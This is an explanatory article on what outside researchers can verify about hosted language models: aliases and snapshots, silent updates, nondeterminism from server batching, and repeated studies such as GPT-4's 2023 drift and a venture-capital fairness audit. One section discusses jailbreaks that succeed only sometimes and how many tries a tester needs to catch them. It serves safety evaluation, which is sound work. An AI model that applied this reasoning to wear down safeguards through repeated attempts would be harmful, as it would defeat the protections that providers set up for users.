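# Evaluating language models through hosted APIs: what outside researchers can verify about model versions

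## What an API user can see of a hosted model

A hosted language model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Users send it text over the internet but never have a copy of the model. They reach it either through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive the answers. The network address that accepts the requests is called a hosted endpoint. Most frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are available only in this form.

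The alternative to a hosted model is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and puts out text. A researcher who tests an open-weight model can keep the file and run the same model again in five years, while one who tests a hosted model keeps only the answers and a model name. Regulators and scientists rely on such tests, and how useful the results from a hosted model are a year later depends on whether the name still refers to the same model.

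### Why companies host their models

Hosting protects an expensive asset, the model's weights, because users receive only the model's answers. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, and a thief who obtains them has the whole product. Competitors can still train a model to imitate the answers, which gives a provider some reason to guard the details of its system as well as the weights. Michaelov and colleagues attribute the growing scarcity of information about commercial models to companies' wish to preserve a competitive advantage.

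A host can also monitor for misuse and restrict access, which a developer cannot do with a copy that somebody has downloaded. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a customer's application.

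A provider can also repair a hosted model without customers changing their code. In September 2025, users of the Chinese developer DeepSeek were complaining that its model mixed Chinese with English and produced stray characters. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that the company put a corrected model behind its existing API names. Anyone running a downloaded copy of the earlier model would have kept the fault until they replaced the file. Control over the hosted model also lets a provider withdraw it altogether.

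These are good reasons to host models, but they don't justify every decision to withhold details of how the models are run. Together AI, an inference host (a company that serves other developers' models), publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) identifies six other inference hosts that don't, and treats the omission as a choice about documentation, since Together AI has shown that disclosure is feasible. The case for secrecy looks stronger for safety filters, because a user who learns exactly what triggered a filter can use that information to evade it.

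### From the request to the answer

A researcher who sends a question to a hosted endpoint controls the text, the model name and some optional settings, such as the temperature, which adjusts how random the choice of words is. Everything between the request and the answer belongs to the serving stack, which the provider controls.

The provider's software first selects a model to run, usually the one named in the request. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a practitioner's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes automated monitors that check for suspicious cybersecurity activity and send flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in that field. Answering with a different model from the one requested is called a fallback.

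Which model answers a request, and with which safeguards, can depend on who sends it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells approved customers that the model an alias resolves to "can change and depends on your approved access". For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that customers who have the right approval and set a particular field in the request get a model that refuses fewer cybersecurity tasks, while everyone else gets the standard safeguards. Two laboratories could therefore send the same question under the same model name and test different systems.

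Safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers, may act at several points. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks on a user it suspects, and if a check fails, the user receives no text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also describes a system that monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour asynchronously, without changing the answer or making the user wait.

The model often receives more text than the researcher wrote. Providers can prepend a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, and Michaelov and colleagues report that the great majority of chat products use a hidden one. Language models are very sensitive to small differences in their prompts, so this hidden text can change the output considerably. Settings that look like technical controls may also be passed to the model as prompt text. According to the developer's blog post *What is reasoning*,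 choosing low reasoning effort in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, amounts to adding the line "Reasoning: low" to the system prompt.

The model's weights are first used at this stage. The model reads the text as tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one by some decoding rule, and repeats. The provider may have stored the weights at reduced precision to save memory and money. This is called quantization, and it can change the answers. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Together AI states that it serves the model in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq, which serves the same weights, does not disclose the precision it uses. The chips also process many customers' requests in batches, and both the hardware and the batching can alter the arithmetic enough to change an answer.

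A chat product adds another layer to what the API provides, so testing the API does not test the app. In DeepSeek's app, web search, file reading and safety checks work together with the model. DeepSeek did not offer these functions to API customers until November 2026, and customers choose which ones to switch on, including the safety check. The models themselves can also differ. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek upgraded V4-Flash in its API but not in its app or on its website.

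Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to a deployed system into a model layer (the weights, including quantization), a system layer (system prompts, classifiers, routing, tools) and a surface layer (differences between the chat product and the API). They observe that governance rules mostly address the model layer, although many changes happen at the system layer.

### Family names, aliases and snapshots

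"GPT-5" is a family name, which covers a whole product line. The longer name gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot, meant to denote one fixed version. An alias is a name that the provider points to newer versions over time. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's cloud documentation as saying that an auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model". Anthropic also tells customers that its aliases update.

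The form of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version, so users have to find out what each provider promises about each name. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model", and the only snapshot it lists there is the undated gpt-6-astra. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation but documents the new names as fixed. The name deepseek-v4-flash includes a version number, but DeepSeek put a retrained model behind it in July 2026 and redirected it to V4.1 Flash in September.

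The name deepseek-chat has the best-documented history of any alias. DeepSeek announced ten releases under that name between May 2024 and December 2025.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Score on an instruction-following test up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better coding, mathematics and role-play |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Chat and coding models merged |
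| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Score on the MATH-500 test up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New main version, API unchanged |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on the AIME mathematics test up from 39.6 to 59.4 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | Name now selects the non-thinking mode of a hybrid model |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Fixes for language mixing and stray characters |
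| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Non-thinking mode of the new model |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Non-thinking mode of the new model |

The gaps between model changes vary, and some are very short. A researcher who collected data under this name from 15 to 30 September 2025 would have tested three models but might have reported the results as coming from one. In March 2025 the mathematics score rose by nearly twenty points, which is large enough to reverse a comparison with a rival model.

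In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed its DeepSeek Chat alias at V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the alias on 24 July. The tracking site *DeepSeek Chat (legacy alias)* listed it as retired in September. The name deepseek-flash now works the same way. On 17 October 2026 DeepSeek moved it to a newer version of V4.1 Flash and told customers to keep using the same name for the latest model.

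### What the response records

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces, shows a complete example. The example response contains an identifier, a time, the answer's text, the reason the model stopped, and token counts (19 for the prompt and 10 for the answer). It also has fields for the model (here gpt-6.2-astra) and the service tier, the speed and price class in which OpenAI processed the request.

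The name in the model field is the served-model string. Recording it is useful because it sometimes reveals a substitution. In Codex, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a rerouted request shows up both in a notice to the user and in this field. But the provider writes the string, and outsiders cannot check it independently. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) logged the string for 226,800 calls to models from five providers, and it matched the requested name every time. This shows only that the two labels agreed, since a provider could change the precision, the filters or the system prompt and still truthfully return the same string.

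Two other fields used to give outsiders a little more information. The backend fingerprint was a code for the configuration the model ran on, and users could watch it for changes. OpenAI now marks it as deprecated, along with the seed setting that was supposed to make answers more repeatable. Log probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens, carry much finer information than the text because they can shift while the chosen words stay the same. The interface can return them for up to twenty candidate tokens at each position. With the GPT-6 models, however, OpenAI tells developers to remove the logprobs setting whenever reasoning is on, so logprobs are unavailable for GPT-6 Astra, which has no mode with reasoning off.

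Most of a model's reasoning is also hidden from API users. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the company does not expose it. Developers can request a summary, obtain an encrypted copy to send back with the next request, and see how many reasoning tokens the model used. In one of the guide's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer cannot read about 86% of the output tokens they pay for.

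API responses reveal even less about the rest of the serving stack. The example response has no field for numerical precision, hardware, or any system prompt that OpenAI added. A blocked request may return an explicit error, but users can't tell from an answer whether it passed through any classifiers. Although a fallback may show in the model field, Abraham and Bucknall found no provider among the nine they examined whose responses disclose internal routing.

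### Kinds of change, and what an outsider can ask about them

Facchini distinguishes two ways a test result can go out of date. In version drift, the model name still refers to the same model, but the provider has changed how it serves that model, for example through new infrastructure, filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. The history of deepseek-chat is an example of product drift, as is Google's decision to route requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash from 8 October 2026.

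The two kinds of drift are not perfectly distinct. If a provider quantizes a model, its stored weights change, and it is debatable whether the result is still "the same model". The two kinds may also look identical to an API user.

In a scorecard of providers' practices, Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that no public notice ties to a named version and a date. The ten deepseek-chat releases were not silent, because DeepSeek's log gives a version and a date for each, though customers who never read the log were just as exposed to them. A stricter safety classifier introduced without notice would be a silent update even if the weights did not change.

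It helps to keep three questions apart when a hosted model seems to behave differently.

- Did the output change?
- What caused the change?
- Is this the model that the published evaluation describes?

An outsider can often tell whether the output has changed by sending the same requests again and comparing the answers, as long as the comparison accounts for the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. Finding no difference does not rule out changes that affect other kinds of requests. For example, if a provider alters a filter for biology questions, a set of arithmetic problems will not reveal the change.

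The cause of a fault is much harder to identify than the fault itself. In the OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a user reported that one type of reasoning summary had started coming back empty. Someone else reproduced the fault on three models and passed it to OpenAI. Repeating the request confirmed the fault but could not show whether the models, the summariser or the API code caused it. Outsiders cannot separate what the language model in a closed system does from what the components around it do, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem.

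A served model may have behaved the same way every day since its launch and still differ from the version that the developer tested for its safety report. To verify that the two are the same, an outsider needs a chain of custody, a checkable link from the evaluated model to the served one, which the served-model string does not provide.

Some research needs none of this. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs and for solutions that people can verify independently. If a hosted system writes a correct mathematical proof, the proof stays correct even if the provider later changes the system. A measured refusal rate, however, describes only the system that answered on the day of the test and may no longer hold after such a change.

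## Why the same request gives different answers

Hosted models are usually nondeterministic, meaning they can give different outputs for the same request under the same settings. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest comes from rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and remains when the user turns the randomness off. Two different answers to the same request therefore don't show that the provider changed anything. To detect a change, outside researchers have to know how large this ordinary variation is.

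### Sampling, temperature and seeds

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The same weights and the same text should produce the same scores, so in theory greedy decoding gives the same answer every time.

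A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, and some APIs accept one so that users can repeat a sampled answer. This works only if the probabilities stay exactly the same. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.7310 and the seed produces the draw 0.7309, which selects it. If the probability falls to 0.7308, the same draw selects a different token. A seed also doesn't fix the model version, and new weights or a new system prompt change the probabilities. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that OpenAI's seed did not give full reproducibility and that the backend fingerprint changed frequently. Anthropic's API does not accept a seed.

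Many current models don't let users set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, as Opus 4.7 did. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a custom temperature but ignores it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The behaviour can also depend on whether a request goes directly to the provider or through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on Opus 4.7, so a researcher who uses the gateway may see no error and report a temperature of zero that the model never used.

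Some hosted models reject or ignore a request for temperature zero, which can undermine comparisons between models. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) requested temperature zero on every call. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 always ran at zero, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected the setting every time and ran at their defaults, so their scores contain random variation that the other two models' scores do not. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested fourteen hosted deployments in October 2026, each a single model reached through one route. Eight rejected temperature zero and four ignored it. The other two, both Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at zero.

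### Why the order of addition matters

Even true greedy decoding can give different answers, because computers round. They store a model's scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the machine rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because the machine rounds 1,008 up.

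Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up thousands of numbers to get a single result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a short program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. The exact sum is zero.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of addition would differ between two identical requests. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide the work among many cores. In some GPU programs, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, but the operations a model needs to produce text normally avoid this. Thinking Machines Lab rejected the common explanation that this effect makes language models' answers vary. Its researchers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched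 to the last bit.

### From server load to a different sentence

The same request can give different answers because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many other people are using the server. When a batch is large, each core can compute one request's sum from start to finish. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals.

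In the three-digit example, one core working through the list alone gets 1,000. If a second core adds the two 4s separately, the combined total is 1,010 because the same numbers were grouped differently. The same thing happens in a model's matrix multiplications, in the steps that rescale numbers between layers, and in attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones.

The server would produce the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but each customer controls only one request in the set and can't see the others. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted endpoints are nondeterministic, including those that don't run on GPUs. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers under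 greedy decoding. A provider that runs one model on several kinds of chip adds to the variation caused by load.

Most of these shifts are harmless because the top token usually leads by a wide margin, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how far the probabilities move. They ran four open-weight models on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei Ascend chip, mixing each test question with others in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They compared runs only up to the first token that differed, so the model had always read the same text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and by similar amounts across that range, while probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip.

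A model that gives most of its chosen tokens a probability near 1, or that writes short answers, will look more repeatable than a model with less lopsided probabilities or longer answers on the same server. Fu and colleagues suggest that a researcher could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how much an answer would vary between runs. That isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't return log probabilities for it.

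One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own output. Reasoning models are especially sensitive to this because they may write thousands of tokens before the answer begins. A small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes to a different final answer.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

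Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers set the temperature to zero, turned reasoning mode off, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. In theory every answer should have been the same, but they got 80 distinct ones. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

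All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, and most graders would accept either. The eight "New York City" answers can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct answers, so the "Queens" answers must have split into at least 72 later.

The researchers then rewrote the operations so that the software groups each request's sum in the same way regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. Attention was the hardest part. Standard software may cut a long text into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead. If the size is 256 tokens, for example, it always cuts a 1,000-token text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about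 Feynman were identical.

The fix makes generation slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The researchers had not tried hard to optimise it. Other developers have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the team behind the serving software SGLang did so.

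Suzuki repeated the comparison in 2026 with long documents and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Eight senders submitted requests to one server at the same time. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier run without competing requests. With it off, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts. Batch invariance slowed the run by 18%, much less than in the 2025 test.

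This kind of determinism holds only for one fixed configuration. When Suzuki moved the whole system to a different type of GPU, the model's verdict changed on 30 of the same 650 prompts. If a hosted endpoint were deterministic, outsiders could treat a single changed answer as evidence that something in the serving stack had changed, and exact replay could help them prove which model had answered. But none of the fourteen hosted deployments Suzuki tested was deterministic across all the prompts.

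### How often hosted models repeat themselves

Several research groups measured how often models repeat their own output in 2026, and their results range from almost never to almost always. The most widely applicable figures come from *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, in which Rover, Siqueira and colleagues report 4,104 experiments on eight models and five API providers. They gave the models scientific abstracts to summarise or turn into structured data, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed where the API accepted one. Models behind an API exactly reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on the researchers' own machines.

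Suzuki points out that the 22.1% averages only the two API models that Rover and colleagues tested on every task, so it is not a rate for hosted models in general. Individual results varied widely. When extracting data from abstracts, DeepSeek's chat model had an exact-match rate of 80% and GPT-4 had one of 44%. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web before it answers, had rates between 1% and 10%. The local models were also much smaller than most of the hosted ones, which may have made them more repeatable. To check this, Rover and colleagues ran the same Llama 3 8B weights locally and through Together AI, and attributed the gap to complex production infrastructure rather than to cloud hosting itself.

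Models from the same developer can differ just as much. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even Haiku's answers varied on some prompts, including a request for a short Python function that recognises palindromes.

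*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which a hosted model at temperature 1 with a fixed seed reproduced none of four outputs, while a server the researchers controlled reproduced 34 of 34. The hosted model's responses contained no backend fingerprint, so the researchers couldn't rule out that a server along the way had discarded the seed.

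Exact matching is a strict standard, since two answers that differ only by a comma count as different. Rover and colleagues found that the differing texts mostly meant the same thing, with similarity scores above 0.97 out of 1. But such a score can stay high when a single word reverses the conclusion, so it helps to check the conclusions directly. *LLM Stability* (2024) reported that final answers were much more stable than the full text, though rarely the same across all five runs. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models economics problems five times each and found about two changes of final answer for every three sets of five runs.

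Suzuki tested current models and measured changes in the conclusion separately from changes in the wording. Each model read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met a requirement, giving a label such as "Satisfied" and quoting passages as evidence. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts produced any difference across five identical requests on one day.

| Model and route | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Any text differed |
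|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's batch-invariant server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers varied far more through Anthropic's own API than through Amazon's, even with the same version and settings, so a report that names only the model omits the route, which affects the result. When Suzuki reduced the amount of reasoning on eight deployments, the labels became less stable on seven of them. Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system for this kind of assessment and so has an interest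 in the result, but anyone with API access can repeat the hosted half of the experiment.

### Rare failures and the number of tries

Variation of this kind has a direct consequence for safety testing. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to produce something its safeguards should prevent, and many jailbreaks work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of seeing at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

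$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time and may record the model as safe against it. With 60 tries, the chance of seeing it work at least once is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. For the same chance of catching a rarer attack, a tester needs 299 tries if it works 1% of the time and about 3,000 if it works 0.1% of the time. Attackers can keep trying too, and if 1,000 people each try the 0.1% attack once, on average one will succeed.

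By the same formula, a tester who sees no successes in 60 tries can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 5%. Suzuki used five runs to limit costs, and calculates that five identical answers rule out only a rate of change above 45%. A zero in the table therefore means that Suzuki saw no change in five runs, and other outputs may still be fairly common.

If a test does produce successes, the tester should report a range. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that an attack's success rate is a random quantity and that researchers too often publish it as a single number. They use Wilson intervals, a standard way to put error bars on a proportion. By this method, three successes in 60 tries are consistent with a true rate from 1.7% to 13.7%. If another laboratory later finds six successes in 60 tries, its range is 4.7% to 20.1%. The measured rate has doubled, but the ranges overlap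 so much that the safeguards may not have changed. With 30 successes in 600 tries, the range narrows to between 3.5% and 7.0%.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent, so temperature zero is a poor choice for finding rare failures. Under greedy decoding, most of the 60 tries may produce the same output and count as only a few independent tests, while users get sampled answers and see the rarer outputs. A tester who wants to know what users might encounter has to use the same settings they do and accept the variation.

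Outside researchers may also be unable to repeat a prompt enough times. OpenAI can cut off an organisation that keeps crossing its thresholds for high-risk requests, and a tester who sends the same dangerous prompt 300 times looks much like an attacker. Monteuuis and colleagues used harmless prompts on the Claude models because jailbreak prompts would have broken the provider's terms of service.

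### What repeated runs can repair

Repeated runs of a model can produce similar averages even when the individual outputs differ. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), a GPT-5 model wrote hypothetical crises for an investment portfolio. Two runs differed in 43% of the scenario titles and about 45% of the individual shocks, but their overall risk estimates, expressed as multiples of a baseline, differed by only 0.006. Someone who needs the overall risk can rely on such a system, but a regulator who asks to see a particular scenario again will probably get a different one.

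Repeated runs also show how large a change must be for a test to detect it. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0% although nothing had changed. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs differed by at least three percentage points, which many teams would have taken for a decline in quality. A statistical test that compared the runs problem by problem correctly found no significant difference in any pair.

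Arnob estimates from these data that a single run can reliably detect only changes of about eight points or more. Five repeats lower this threshold to 3.6 points, and ten repeats on 500 problems lower it to 1.4. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the spread to 0.67 points, but the answer to one problem still changed.

Error bars cover only the variation that occurred while the tester was collecting data. In Suzuki's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on the first day, for every prompt. The runs agreed again on the second day, but the label had changed for one prompt on one route and for two on the other. Repeats on the first day alone would have made the labels look perfectly stable. The model name was the same on both days. Google may have changed something, or the requests may have reached different hardware, but the answers don't show which.

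A larger sample can make a mistake look more certain. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time until the provider tightens a filter, and never works afterwards. A tester who makes 300 tries before the change and 300 after it will find about 30 successes and report a rate of 5%, with error bars from 3.5% to 7.0%, although the true rate was never 5%. Tests that separate noise from a changed model could detect the change, but only if the tester has kept the answers in order, with their dates.

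## Repeating a study under the same model name

The most direct way to check whether a hosted model has changed is to repeat an old study under the same model name and compare the results. A comparison of two versions of GPT-4 made this method famous in 2023, and critics soon disputed what the changes in scores meant.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots. It also switched the undated name gpt-4 from the March version to the June one, so customers who used that name got the new model without changing anything.

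In one task, GPT-4 had to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. On a set of programming problems, the share of its answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected within days that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that couldn't tell primes from composites would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". Narayanan and Kapoor also tested composite numbers and found that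 the March version mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "not prime". In the programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code. The marks look tidy in a chat window but stop the program from running if software copies the whole answer into a file.

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, using an equal mix of primes and composites. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give, and they attributed part of the drop to the June version no longer working through the steps when asked. Once they removed the formatting marks, more of the June code passed than the March code. The critics were therefore right that the original figures were weak evidence about ability. But software that ran GPT-4's raw output would still have broken in June, and a researcher repeating a March experiment would have got different results.

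### One prompt at three dates

Facchini used a much larger experiment to test whether a fairness audit of a hosted model still describes that model a year later. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, described a start-up with an AI language-learning tool, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university varied. Facchini used 36 names, half of them female, from six origin groups, and six universities, three elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each of the 216 combinations was sent 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model for one pitch.

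The three rounds took place on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026. They made 248,400 calls in total, most of them in the October round, which added five other start-up pitches. The preference for graduates of elite universities was useful for the experiment because it is large and appears in every model, so a change in it is easier to notice. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair.

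Of the four models from the first round, only the OpenAI snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name a year later. Facchini measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the typical spread of the amounts. In September 2025, founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average, a d of 0.47. A year later, the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37. The table shows five of the nine effects in the audit.

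| Comparison, GPT-4.1 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite against non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French against White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese against US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British against US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Female against male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

GPT-4.1 favoured founders with French names in 2025 but showed no sign of this in September 2026. The elite-university effect also fell, almost entirely because Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. The advantages of Oxford over Sussex and Tsinghua over Harbin hardly changed.

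The statistics support a change in the overall pattern but not in any particular effect. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so under the test's assumptions a difference this large would occur about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. Testing nine effects separately makes a false positive more likely, so Facchini applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. The stricter version of the analysis also counts the 36 names, not the 5,400 calls, as the independent units, because 150 calls about one founder reveal little about how the model treats other names. No single effect changed significantly in this analysis. For elite education, p was 0.084 before the correction and 0.585 after it.

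However, a test based on 36 names could easily miss a real change. It can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.18 or more in the elite-university effect, and the measured shift was 0.10.

The October round provides a rough measure of ordinary variation. Over those five weeks, the elite-university effect moved by only 0.01, and none of the nine effects changed detectably. Noise is therefore less likely to explain the larger changes over the year, but Facchini made only one such repeat per model and acknowledges that this is too few to estimate normal variation. As Suzuki found with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model's answers can be consistent throughout one day and different the next. Facchini also settled on the hypothesis after seeing the first two rounds of data, which makes the joint test less convincing than if the prediction had come first.

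### Why the answers don't reveal the cause

If GPT-4.1 did change, OpenAI may have altered the weights or only the way it served them. Both kinds of change affect next-token probabilities, but the tester sees only the generated text. Suppose that when the prompt contains "Harvard", the model becomes slightly less likely to begin the investment amount with 150 and slightly more likely to begin it with 120. Further training, quantization or different hardware could each cause this shift, and the tester couldn't tell which from the investment amounts.

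Facchini therefore claims only that the output returned under the same model name was different in 2026, and treats version drift as an interpretation. The saved prompt files from the two Septembers are byte-for-byte identical, so the prompt did not cause the difference. OpenAI tells customers that it adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but no public document records such an adjustment affecting GPT-4.1 between the two dates.

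Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 had in a year. Its elite-university effect rose from d = 0.71 in September 2026 to d = 0.88 in October, and the change remained significant after the correction at the level of names. In euros, the gap nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to about €71,000, but d rose proportionally less because the amounts also became more spread out. The share of answers that were exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%.

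The served-model string for Claude, the test software and its settings were the same in both rounds. In the October run, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the remaining twenty took 18, so conditions on Anthropic's servers had evidently changed partway through. Different hardware or fewer customers could explain the increase in speed. With a single repeat, Facchini can't say whether the larger effect was a lasting change or noise.

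Comparing results from only two dates can be misleading. The effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, halved over the same five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also varied within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini concludes that the model is unstable on this task and doesn't count the October result as drift.

### Retired models and their successors

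By June 2026, the other three models from September 2025 were no longer available through Facchini's original access routes. Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-call service on 14 May, Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. DeepSeek-V3.1 has public weights, so a researcher with enough hardware can still run it, but nobody outside Google can run Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot on 14 January 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the year-long comparison.

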